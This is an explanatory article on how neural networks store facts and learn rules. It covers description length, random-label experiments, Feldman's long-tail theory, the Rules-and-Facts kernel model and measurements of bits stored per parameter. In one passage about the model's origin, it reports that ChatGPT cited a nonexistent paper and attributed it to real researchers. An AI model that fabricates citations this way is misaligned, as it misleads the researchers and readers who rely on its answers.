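# Learned algorithms and stored facts in neural networks, and how to reason about parameter spaces with a trillion dimensions

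## Stored facts, learned algorithms and the space of parameters

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Programmers write the arithmetic that combines these numbers with an input, and training sets their values by repeating small corrections until the network's outputs match a large collection of examples. The resulting values enable networks to recognise faces, translate and write software, although no person wrote down the steps they follow.

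Some of those values must hold stored facts, meaning answers that nothing else in the network implies. For example, nobody could work out that Canberra is the capital of Australia from the country's size, climate or language. But anyone who can carry digits can work out that 4,718 + 2,356 is 7,074, even if they have never seen that sum before. A procedure like this, held in the weights, is a learned algorithm, and it gives right answers even to inputs that training never included. Researchers disagree about how much of a trained network is stored facts and how much is learned algorithms, and about what evidence could settle the question.

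### A network as a point

Most networks work in layers. A layer takes in a row of numbers, multiplies them by some of the weights, adds other weights to the results, and passes these through a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice turns every negative number into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The next layer does the same to the output. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) writes the whole network as a function $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. In a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, the input is text and the output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

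Training aims to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts its data. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the logarithm is base 2, the loss is in bits. For example, if the next token is "Canberra", a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/1,024 gives 10 bits.

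A toy network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows how training lowers the loss. Suppose the network multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$, and the only training example is that the input 1 should give 3. With squared error, the loss is $(uv-3)^2$, which is 4 at $u=1$, $v=1$. Calculus gives a slope of −4 for each weight there, so raising either weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope by a small fraction of that slope, say a tenth. Both weights rise to 1.4, the loss falls to about 1.08, and the step repeats from the new values. Training a large model consists of essentially this step, repeated many times on fresh batches of examples.

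The two weights are coordinates on a map. Each point is one complete network, the loss is the height of the ground, and training is a walk downhill. The loss is zero at (1, 3), at (3, 1) and at every other point on the curve $uv=3$. All of these networks compute the same function from different weights. Around each of these points, the loss rises faster in some directions than in others. From (1, 3), raising $u$ by 0.1 increases the loss to 0.09, raising $v$ by 0.1 increases it only to 0.01, and moving along the curve leaves it at zero. Curvature is how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from a point in a given direction.

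A real model has the same kind of map with more coordinates. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) identifies Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as the largest open model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Such a model need not use all its weights at once. The earlier Kimi K3, which has the same total, uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, according to the model summary in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Kimi K3.1 Pro may not remain the largest for long, since Lü (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, reported that the Chinese company Zhipu expected to release a model of about 3 trillion parameters in December. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a single point in a parameter space of 2.8 trillion dimensions, where intuitions from a flat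 map often fail.

### What a rule saves

Addition modulo 113 is a popular test case because it is small enough to write out in full. It works like arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours. You add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 50 + 60 gives 110 and 100 + 50 gives 37.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. A table of the answers in a fixed order needs $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits for each, or about 87,000 bits altogether. The rule fits in one line of the programming language Python:

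`print([(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)])`

That line has 58 characters. At 8 bits a character it takes 464 bits, and it reproduces the entire table.

Description length is the number of bits in the shortest available description of something, and for this table it has just dropped from 87,000 to 464. Kolmogorov complexity, the ideal version of the measure, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, whether or not anyone has found that program. Changing the programming language shifts it by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. A working program gives only an upper bound, because a shorter one may always exist.

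Most tables have no such shortcut. There are far fewer short programs than possible tables, so if the 12,769 cells are filled with random numbers from 0 to 112, the chance that some program saves more than ten bits is at most about one in a thousand. The world's capitals resemble the random table more than the addition table. Picking each country's capital from a thousand candidate cities takes about ten bits. Mexico City and Luxembourg can be guessed from their countries' names, but Canberra can't.

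A good deal of real data lies in between. Suppose someone corrupts 100 answers in the addition table. Freeborn uses a standard formula for such cases, the minimum description length:

$$L(D,H) = L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

Here $L(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H)$ is the length of the extra information needed to recover the data from it. The rule still takes 464 bits. Each exception takes about 13.6 bits to identify the cell and 6.8 for its contents, so a hundred of them take about 2,050. The total, around 2,500 bits, is still a small fraction of the table's length. For a language model, the second term is the total loss over the training text, in bits, which is why researchers often describe training as compression.

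Description length also matters for unseen inputs. Suppose training covers 30 per cent of the table, or 3,831 answers. A lookup table of those answers, the rule, and every one of the $113^{8938}$ ways to fill in the remaining cells fit the training data perfectly, so something else about training must determine which one the network learns. Freeborn treats memorisation as the limiting case in which the description grows with the number of examples rather than with the complexity of the pattern behind them. But a short description can still be a bad one. For example, an image classifier can compress its training photographs by relying on backgrounds that happen to go with the labels, and it will then fail when the backgrounds change.

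### Three accounts of what training produces

In February 2023 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang wrote in the *New Yorker* that ChatGPT was a "blurry JPEG" of the web. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail. Willison (2023) summarised the analogy as comparing ChatGPT to a very lossy compression algorithm that fills the gaps with grammatically correct interpolation. On this account a language model is a compressed store of text, and a wrong date in a fluent paragraph is like a smudge in the picture.

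Much supports this account. A model has to store facts like capitals, and researchers have extracted passages of training text word for word from language models. The store would also have to be lossy. People's Daily reports that one recent model for South-East Asian languages was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is about 13 tokens for every parameter of even the largest open model. Researchers have measured how many bits one parameter can hold. Chiang also pointed out that the best way to compress a file of a million worked sums is to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator. A model that did this would contain an algorithm as well as stored data, but he did not think the ChatGPT of 2023 had done so.

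A network could also use a patchwork of heuristics, which falls between a table and a calculator. Each heuristic is a narrow rule that gives the right answer, or narrows it down, for one range of inputs. Addition modulo 113 has many such rules. If both numbers are 56 or less, their sum is always below 113, so ordinary addition works. This rule covers 3,249 cells, about a quarter of the table. Swapping the two numbers never changes the answer, which cuts a full table almost in half, to 6,441 entries. With enough rules like these, a network could answer most questions without a general algorithm for modular addition.

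The philosopher Freeborn defends a version of this account, called "fractured understanding". Freeborn argues that networks do pick up real regularities, but that their competence often consists of locally reliable fragments and seldom of a few principles that apply everywhere. The best evidence is that the models beat people at some hard tasks and fail at others that people find easy. Freeborn also cites a small experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a network on even numbers to return whatever number it received. The network worked on nearby even numbers but produced nonsense for odd ones.

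Freeborn also offers a geometric picture, in which a network built from the bent function described above is a surface of flat facets joined at their edges, and training adjusts the facets until they lie close to the data. The picture is true, but it doesn't show which account is right, because a network of this type that carried out an exact algorithm would also consist of flat facets.

The third and most ambitious account is that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, amounts to program synthesis, a search for short programs that explain the data. Versions of the idea are common among researchers at the leading AI companies, more often in conversation than in print. The ideal is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s. This method considers every possible program, gives a program of $n$ bits the weight $2^{-n}$, discards those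 that contradict the data and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. After 30 per cent of the addition table, the rule has a weight of about $2^{-464}$ and a lookup table of the answers so far has about $2^{-26000}$, so the rule determines the prediction. Over any sequence of data, the method's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which depends on that predictor's complexity. No computer can run the method, and even the approximations take exponential time. The hypothesis is that gradient descent finds similar programs in an entirely different way.

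Some of the evidence for this comes from networks that researchers have taken apart. In a small network trained on part of the modulo-113 table, they found a working procedure based on trigonometry. It formed at around the time the network began to answer questions it had not seen, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the units that respond to cars take input from units that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. The same simple edge detectors are used to recognise many different objects, and one would expect this reuse of parts in a program but not in a lookup table.

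A method that has to approximate every smooth function of $d$ inputs to within an error $\varepsilon$ needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ parameters, where $r$ measures how smooth the functions are. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $r = 1$, this requires about ten trillion parameters for just 13 inputs, and a small photograph has thousands. Image classifiers work anyway, so the tasks they learn must have some special structure. Advocates of program synthesis think the structure is that of a computation built up in steps. But natural images may instead occupy only a low-dimensional part of the space of possible images, which Freeborn discusses as the manifold hypothesis, and a patchwork could exploit that just as well.

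The advocates concede several problems with their view. A program is discrete, and changing one instruction can change everything it does. Weights vary smoothly, so a network that adds can be changed gradually into one that recites stored answers, with no clear boundary between them, and there is no settled definition of which points in parameter space count as which program. It is also unclear how training would favour short programs, since the loss does not normally include program length and gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Clean examples are rare, and with current tools researchers can explain only a small part of what happens inside large language models. The advocates usually reply that these tools look at the wrong level, as if someone tried to understand a video game by probing single transistors. That may well explain why evidence is missing, but it is not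 evidence for their view.

The accounts come apart most clearly in what they lead one to expect:

| | On unseen inputs | In storage | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed store | Right near the stored examples, plausible guesses elsewhere | Bits grow with the number of facts | Many separate associations, with little computation between question and answer |
| Patchwork of heuristics | Right within the range of some rule, with abrupt failures outside | Bits grow with the number of ranges | Many small parts, each active on some inputs, whose outputs add up |
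| Short programs | Right wherever the rule applies, even far from the training data | Bits level off once the rule is in place | Fewer parts, connected in steps and reused across inputs |

One network may well do all three. English text contains the names of capital cities, which follow no rule, and plurals, where a rule gives "houses" but "mice" has to be memorised. The corrupted addition table showed that a rule plus a list of exceptions can be far shorter than a list alone, so even a perfect compressor would store some things and compute others. Freeborn concludes from the experiments so far that the same model memorises some material while generalising broadly, and that word-for-word recall is very rare relative to everything else the models do. A model could even store "2 + 2 = 4" as a familiar string and also be able to compute it, and the right answer would not reveal which method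 produced it.

We also can't tell from a network's design alone whether it will memorise its training data or learn patterns that apply to new data. In a 2017 experiment that Freeborn describes, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted these labels perfectly, which they could only do by memorising them. Networks of the same design classified new photographs well when trained on the true labels.

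## Theory: when one network can learn a rule and store exceptions

Textbook learning theory treated memorisation and generalisation as opposed. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, quote the old slogan that "generalization begins where memorization ends". Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of a model's flexibility, gave the slogan a mathematical basis. To compute it, a theorist labels the training inputs at random, as if by coin flip, and works out how closely the best setting of the model can match those labels. If no setting does much better than chance, a good fit to the real labels must reflect a real pattern, and the model will do about as well on new data. The theory gives no such guarantee when some setting can match all the random labels.

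### Fitting random labels

The random-label experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) came close to measuring this quantity directly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network with 1.65 million parameters fitted true and random labels equally well. On new photographs, it scored 85.75 per cent after training on true labels and 9.78 per cent, about chance, after training on random ones. A larger network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor.

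A guarantee based only on the network's flexibility must be the same in both cases, but the results were 76 points apart. Regularisation, meaning any method of restraining a model during training, doesn't explain the difference either. The runs above used none, and adding two common kinds raised the network's score on true labels only to 89.05 per cent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that these networks generalise despite not being a simple class of models, even in effect.

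Theorists have since found many models that fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predict well, which they call benign overfitting. Lampinen (2026), in *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, describes the usual account, in which the model learns the common structure and departs from it only near the odd examples. A new input that isn't close to any of them therefore gets the ordinary answer. This shows that memorising can be harmless, but not that it is useful, since a model that ignored the wrong labels might do just as well or better.

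### Why rare cases may have to be stored

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a reason to want a network to store exceptions. Real data has a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. Suppose that exactly one of 50,000 training photographs shows a penguin, and that a model couldn't infer its label from the other birds. If penguins make up about one in 50,000 of all photographs, storing the label will help the model label future penguins. If no similar photograph will ever come up again, storing the label won't help, but it will do almost no harm. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the best policy is to store the label in both.

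The same goes for a mislabelled rare example, as long as its label was more likely to be right than any other label. It doesn't hold for a mislabelled example of a common kind, because the other examples of that kind reveal the mistake.

Feldman turned this into a lower bound on the error:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{one-off examples the model gets wrong})$$

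Here $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind of example that appeared exactly once in training. Feldman worked out a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples, in which the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17 per cent of the samples are then the only one of their kind, and each of these that the model gets wrong adds $\tau_1$, about 0.47/50,000, to the error. With ten classes, guessing gets a tenth of them right, so a model that does not memorise loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The lowest possible error in this case is about 15 per cent.

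The argument needs a precise meaning for "memorise". Feldman defines the memorisation of example $i$ as

$$\Pr[\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained without } i].$$

To measure memorisation, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of ImageNet. They scored each photograph by how much more often it was labelled correctly by networks that had trained on it than by networks that hadn't. About 32 per cent of the photographs scored at least 0.3. Removing these from the training set lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The gap is small, but if the memorised labels had been noise, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

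They also looked for single training photographs that clearly improved the networks' accuracy on a particular test photograph. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, and in most of them the two photographs were visibly similar. So the effect Feldman predicted exists, though these strong one-to-one links involve only 2.92 per cent of the test set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results carry over to typical datasets.

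In Feldman's account, memorising one penguin helps a network recognise other penguins, so memorisation still serves generalisation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) extend the idea in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, arguing that memorisation also helps models combine rare features. Capitals are different, because knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't help a network name the capital of Brazil. A network that has to learn both addition and capitals therefore has two separate goals, and the question is whether learning addition interferes with memorising capitals.

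### The Rules-and-Facts model

Farné and colleagues built a model simple enough that they could calculate when one network can both learn a rule and store exceptions. While preparing a talk for March 2025, Zdeborová asked ChatGPT for work on learning and memorising together. It cited a nonexistent paper, attributed to three real researchers who could plausibly have written it, and then suggested the model after some prodding.

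Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers drawn from a bell curve. A hidden list of $d$ weights, $w_\star$, defines the rule. The label is +1 if $w_\star \cdot x$ is positive and −1 if it is negative, so a flat boundary through the origin separates the two labels. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the training labels follow this rule. The other fraction $\varepsilon$, the facts, are set by coin flip, and nothing marks which examples these are. About half of the facts match the rule by chance, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ about 5 per cent of all labels contradict it.

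Two errors measure success:

- The rule error (Farné and colleagues call it the generalisation error) is the chance that the trained model gives a new input a label that breaks the rule.
- The memorisation error is the share of the facts in the training set that the model gets wrong.

During training, the facts are indistinguishable from label noise, but the model is scored differently. A model that smooths over the noise scores well in the usual setting, whereas here its score drops for every fact it fails to store.

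The theory also depends on the sample complexity $\alpha = n/d$, which is the number of training examples per input dimension, and the regularisation strength $\lambda$. Training minimises the total loss on the examples plus a penalty on large weights, equal to $\lambda/2$ times the squared size of the weights. A large $\lambda$ makes the model fit unusual examples less closely, while a $\lambda$ close to zero lets it fit all the training examples as closely as it can. The theory gives exact errors in the limit where $n$ and $d$ both grow without bound and $\alpha$ stays fixed.

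A linear model has one weight per input number, so it can learn only a flat boundary. Its rule error is the angle between its direction and the hidden one, divided by 180 degrees. If the two directions match, the model makes no rule errors but gets half of the facts wrong, because the facts' labels are coin flips that agree with the rule half of the time. To get more facts right, it has to tilt its boundary away from the rule. No value of $\lambda$ makes both errors low.

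The richer models in the theory first pass the input through a very wide layer of random, fixed weights and a nonlinear function, and train only the weights that combine the results. In the limit of infinite width this becomes kernel regression. The output for a new input is then a weighted sum of its similarities to all the training inputs, and the function that measures similarity is the kernel. Let $\rho$ be the overlap between two inputs, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Farné and colleagues prove that only two numbers about the kernel matter here, so that one can replace it with

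$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2.$$

The first term is linear and represents the rule, and the second stores the facts. An example with $d = 10{,}000$ and about 22,000 training inputs shows why they can work together. Two unrelated inputs overlap by about 0.01. If every training input has a weight of 1 with a random sign, the linear terms add up to about 1.5 at a typical new input, so every training example affects the answer everywhere. The second term squares the overlaps, to about 0.0001, and their sum is only about 0.03. But when the new input is one of the training inputs, its overlap with itself is 1, and the second term contributes 1. The second term can therefore correct the answer at each stored example while barely changing it elsewhere, which is a form of benign overfitting.

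Farné and colleagues work through the case of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 2/(1-\varepsilon) \approx 2.22$. Even the best possible method, which knows how the data arose but not the hidden weights or which labels are facts, has a rule error of 0.2008. With squared-error loss and $\lambda$ tuned for the rule, the linear model and two common kernels all reach the same 0.2084. The kernels take their names from their nonlinear functions: erf, a smooth S-shaped curve, and ReLU, the bent function that turns negative numbers into zero. Judged by the rule alone, the three are equally good. Solving the paper's equations for the other quantities shows how much they differ on facts:

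| Model | Rule error, $\lambda$ tuned for the rule | Facts wrong | Rule error, $\lambda$ near zero | Facts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.208 | 24% | 0.229 | 20% |
| erf kernel | 0.208 | 17% | 0.221 | 0% |
| ReLU kernel | 0.208 | 1% | 0.212 | 0% |
| Kernel with the best balance | 0.208 | 0% | 0.208 | 0% |

Any kernel with some $\mu_\star$ can store all the facts, but most pay for it in rule errors. In the last row the price is zero. For squared error, this happens at exactly one balance:

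$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} = \left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)^{-1/2}$$

The best ratio is about 1.03 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The ReLU kernel has a ratio of 1.66 and the erf kernel 3.25, so they leave too little for the facts. With half of the labels random, the best ratio falls to about 0.43. The best ratio doesn't depend on the amount of data.

The hinge loss stops penalising an answer once it is on the right side by a set margin. With this loss, no combination of kernel and $\lambda$ gives both perfect recall and the lowest rule error that any combination can reach. The tuned rule errors are 0.2094 for the linear model, 0.2068 for erf and 0.2031 for ReLU, so the ReLU kernel still comes close to the best possible error.

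As data grows, the best possible rule error falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$, but the error of any kernel method using squared error falls only as $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. Four times the data therefore halves the kernel method's error, while the best possible error falls to a quarter. Numerical results suggest the same for the hinge loss. Nobody knows whether some network can reach the faster rate and also store the facts.

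### Networks that learn their own features

The theory omits much of what makes neural networks interesting. Its rule is a single flat boundary, far simpler than addition modulo 113, and its inputs have no structure. Most importantly, its first layer never changes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that models of this kind often overestimate how much data real networks need, because real networks learn features suited to the task. Theorists have solved particular cases of feature learning but have no unified theory of it.

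Farné and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with photographs from CIFAR-10. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were photographs of cars, each labelled +1 or −1 with equal probability. The training set had 6,144 images, 1,228 of them cars, and they measured the rule error on 2,000 new photographs of cats and dogs. They trained each network once without regularisation, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer exactly for hundreds of values of $\lambda$.

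Random features showed the familiar trade-off, in which the setting with the lowest error on new cats and dogs got many of the cars wrong. Training a two-layer network reduced both errors but didn't quite remove the trade-off. In a four-layer network with about the same number of parameters, the setting with the lowest error on new cats and dogs also gave every car its assigned label. The learned features behaved like the kernel with the best balance, although nobody had set the balance by hand.

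Farné and colleagues don't claim that depth was the cause, and the two networks differed in other ways too. The test was also easier in one respect than the mathematical model, in which facts and rule examples look alike. Cars look very different from cats and dogs, so a network can use the picture to distinguish facts from rule examples. Real language is probably somewhere in between, since a question about a capital usually looks different from a sum, but the irregular plural "mice" looks much like the regular plural "houses".

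### Why shared patterns come first

The experiment doesn't explain how training arrives at such features. Part of the answer may be speed. Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them. The toy network that multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$ is the smallest example. If the two weights start out equal, their product $s$ grows at a rate proportional to $s(\hat{s}-s)$, where $\hat{s}$ is the value that fits the data. Growth is slow at first because there is little to build on, then fast, then slow again as the gap closes. Starting from a small value $s_0$, the product gets halfway after a time

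$$t = \frac{\tau}{2\hat{s}} \ln\left(\frac{\hat{s}}{s_0} - 1\right),$$

where $\tau$ depends only on the step size. Apart from the logarithm, the time is inversely proportional to the strength of the pattern.

With suitable starting weights, larger networks of this type learn the data as separate patterns, each following its own copy of this curve. If 100 inputs with nothing in common all have the same target output, the data contains one pattern of strength 10 (the square root of 100). If each has its own unrelated target, there are 100 patterns of strength 1. The total signal, as a sum of squares, is 100 in both cases. But from $s_0 = 0.001$, the shared pattern is half learned at $t = 0.46\tau$, while the separate ones take until $3.45\tau$, more than seven times as long. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, used this to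 explain why networks learn real data faster than random data. They added noise to the labels and showed that networks learn the strongest parts of the rule first, so stopping training early can keep the rule and leave out much of the noise. A rule that is too weak relative to the noise leaves no usable trace in the training data.

Lampinen describes a similar result by Saxe and Sodhani for nonlinear networks, the Neural Race Reduction, in which the solution that a network learns fastest tends to dominate the others. When a solution applies to many examples, training on each one strengthens it, which gives it an early advantage over storing the answers one by one.

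This explains the order of learning better than it explains the end result. A deep linear network also fits the noise if it trains long enough, and Zhang and colleagues' networks took only moderately longer to fit random labels than true ones. The shared pattern can also be the wrong one, since photograph backgrounds that happen to correlate with the labels are a strong shared signal too.

### Why larger models keep rare tasks

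Larger models learn rare things that smaller ones miss, even though the speed argument seems to count against learning anything rare. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It considers a network that has room for $N$ features and must serve several tasks. Each feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task. The paper proves that the best network keeps the $N$ features with the highest utilities.

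Suppose a common task makes up 95 per cent of the data and a rare one 5 per cent, and each task's features help by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by the task's share of the data, the common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features uses all four for the common task, although it could easily have learned the rare task if trained on it alone. With room for a fifth, it would use that one for the rare task.

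The same competition appears during training. In a small network, a batch of rare examples changes the weights, but the network still makes errors on the common tasks, and training to correct them overwrites the change before the next rare batch arrives. A large network has nearly learned the common tasks, so they hardly move the weights and the changes from rare examples can build up. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then giving all the missed examples at once, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks lost almost everything they had learned about the rare task between batches, while wide networks retained enough for later batches to add to it.

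They then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, using the open OLMo design, on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. One was to compare two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition with arbitrary tokens for the numbers. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them. These models also did well on pairs held out of training, so they had learned more than a list of answers. On modular addition, the ability to solve held-out pairs sometimes emerged through grokking.

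The researchers also checked whether ordinary text pushed the weights along the direction that mattered for the comparison task. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same direction), the average was 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters, though it varied widely from batch to batch. In a model with a billion parameters, the average was practically zero.

Huang and colleagues tested only two invented tasks, in models far smaller than today's largest, and they present their account as a complement to others, such as the idea that larger models need fewer examples. Their account suggests that adding more of the rare task to the training data would be a cheaper remedy than training a larger model. On this account, memorisation also helps a model learn rules, because the model has to retain what it learned from one rare example until the next appears, or it will never have enough of them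 together to find the pattern.

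## Measurements of how much a network can store

In the Rules-and-Facts model, the researchers decide which labels are facts. Web text isn't sorted into facts and rules, so anyone measuring how much a language model has memorised must first subtract what it could have inferred.

### Memorisation as saved bits

Many studies treat a passage as memorised if someone can get the model to produce it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that users can get a model to produce almost any string. A model that can do arithmetic will also give the value of $2^{100}$ whether or not that number was in its training data.

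They count bits instead. A model's loss on a passage, in bits, is also about the size of the file to which the model can compress it, by a method called arithmetic coding. If the trained model compresses a passage better than general knowledge of the data would allow, its weights must contain something about that passage. A second model, the reference, stands in for the general knowledge. The memorisation of a passage $x$ is then

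$$-\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \log_2 \max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\ p_{\text{ref}}(x)\},$$

which is the number of bits that the trained model saves over the reference. If the reference does better, the saving is zero.

Suppose the training text contains a ten-digit phone number. The reference model can only guess the digits at random, so it needs 33 bits to encode them. If the trained model gives the number a probability of 1/2, it needs 1 bit and has memorised the other 32. Encoding the 31 digits of $2^{100}$ by random guessing would take 103 bits, but a reference model that can multiply needs almost none, so a trained model that also gets the digits right has memorised nothing.

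The result depends on the reference. If the reference couldn't multiply, those 103 bits would count as memorisation. For real text, Morris and colleagues use a larger model as the reference, trained on a much larger collection that includes all of the smaller model's training data. That reference can presumably predict that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so if the smaller model can too, the method counts this as generalisation. The method therefore measures information about particular training passages and misses many stored facts.

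### Bits per parameter

Random strings avoid this difficulty because no reference model can predict them better than chance. Any bits that a trained model saves in encoding them must therefore come from its weights. Morris and colleagues drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and a 64-token string carries 704.

They trained small transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, on larger and larger sets of these strings. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters and trained for a million steps. Each model memorised small sets completely, but on larger sets the total amount it memorised stopped growing. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 strings.

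Capacity rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights (half precision) and 3.83 with 32-bit weights (full precision). The usual figure of 3.6 comes from a line fitted through the half-precision results. Doubling the number of bits in each weight raised capacity by only 9 per cent, so most of the extra bits stored nothing about the data. These measurements are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. The fitted figure still predicted, to within 2 per cent on average, how much a model would memorise when the researchers changed the string length or vocabulary size.

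Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store, instead of strings. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and wrote short biographies of them. The wording kept changing, so a model had to store the facts rather than a fixed text. Excluding the name, the facts about each person contain about 47.6 bits, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reused the test. The birth date accounts for 16 of these, the other four attributes for 6.6 to 8.2 each, and the choice of pronoun for 1. The biographies also give the city where each person works, but a model can derive it from the employer once it learns where each company is based.

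After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size, depth or exact design. At that rate, 100 million parameters can store the facts about roughly four million people. After 100 exposures, the models stored 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

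Junk in the training data also reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When seven-eighths of the tokens were junk, the models stored a twentieth as much after 100 exposures as they did without junk. Putting a special token, similar to a web page's domain name, in front of the useful text raised this to half. So 2 bits per parameter applies to clean facts that the model has seen very often, and a model trained on the web will store much less about most of what it reads.

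In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues looked for the smallest transformer that could memorise a set of facts perfectly. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to a random object, as "Paris" and "capital of" are linked to "France". They searched widely for good training settings and allowed up to 40,000 exposures. The network's width, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each token, had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grew exponentially with width.

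This result leaves out the transformer's embedding table, so it does not show that the network stores far more than 2 bits per parameter. The table holds a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, and here every subject had its own token. The largest set had 49,920 facts about 16,640 subjects. At about 14 bits per fact, that is about 700,000 bits. A network of width 19 has 4,617 parameters outside the table, so each would have to hold about 150 bits, which is impossible for a 32-bit number. Including the table adds about 316,000 parameters and brings the figure to 2.18 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues report 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all sets of 1,560 facts or more. Nobody knows whether the logarithmic law holds for much larger sets.

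They also built sets in which some facts followed from others. In one, a third relation combined the first two, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". Networks memorised these sets at smaller widths than random sets of the same size, so they were using the rule to save space. But this happened only after the thorough search for training settings. When the researchers tuned just the learning rate and batch size, the rule-based sets needed as much width as the random ones. Poor training can therefore prevent a network from compressing data that follows a rule.

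It isn't clear why Morris and colleagues got 3.6 bits and the others about 2. Repetition doesn't seem to explain the gap between Morris and colleagues and Basareh and colleagues, since the strings in one study and the facts in the other each came up tens of thousands of times. The gap may arise because Morris and colleagues add up partial information about every string, while Basareh and colleagues accept only perfect recall of the whole set.

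### When the text outgrows the model

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text, after removing duplicates. As the training set grew, memorisation rose until it reached the model's capacity, then fell as the model began to replace details of particular passages with patterns common to many.

The loss on new text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the set exceeded it. Researchers call this double descent, because the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store passages one by one has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalisation. They call the change "grokking", although here the training set grows rather than the training time.

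With the largest training sets, the models completed passages they had trained on about as often as passages they had never seen, so almost all of this apparent recall came from predictable text. It also became hard to tell from the loss whether a passage had been in the training set. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a simple test of this scored 0.96 at 0.8 training tokens per parameter and 0.55 at 7, where 0.5 is guessing. Current models usually train on more than 7 tokens per parameter.

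These are averages, with exceptions. One model with 20 million parameters, trained well past its capacity on mostly English text, could reproduce an entire Japanese sequence from its first token. Of the twenty passages it had memorised most, seventeen contained text in languages other than English. These passages resemble the long tail in Feldman's theory, because learning the patterns of English doesn't help a model predict Japanese.

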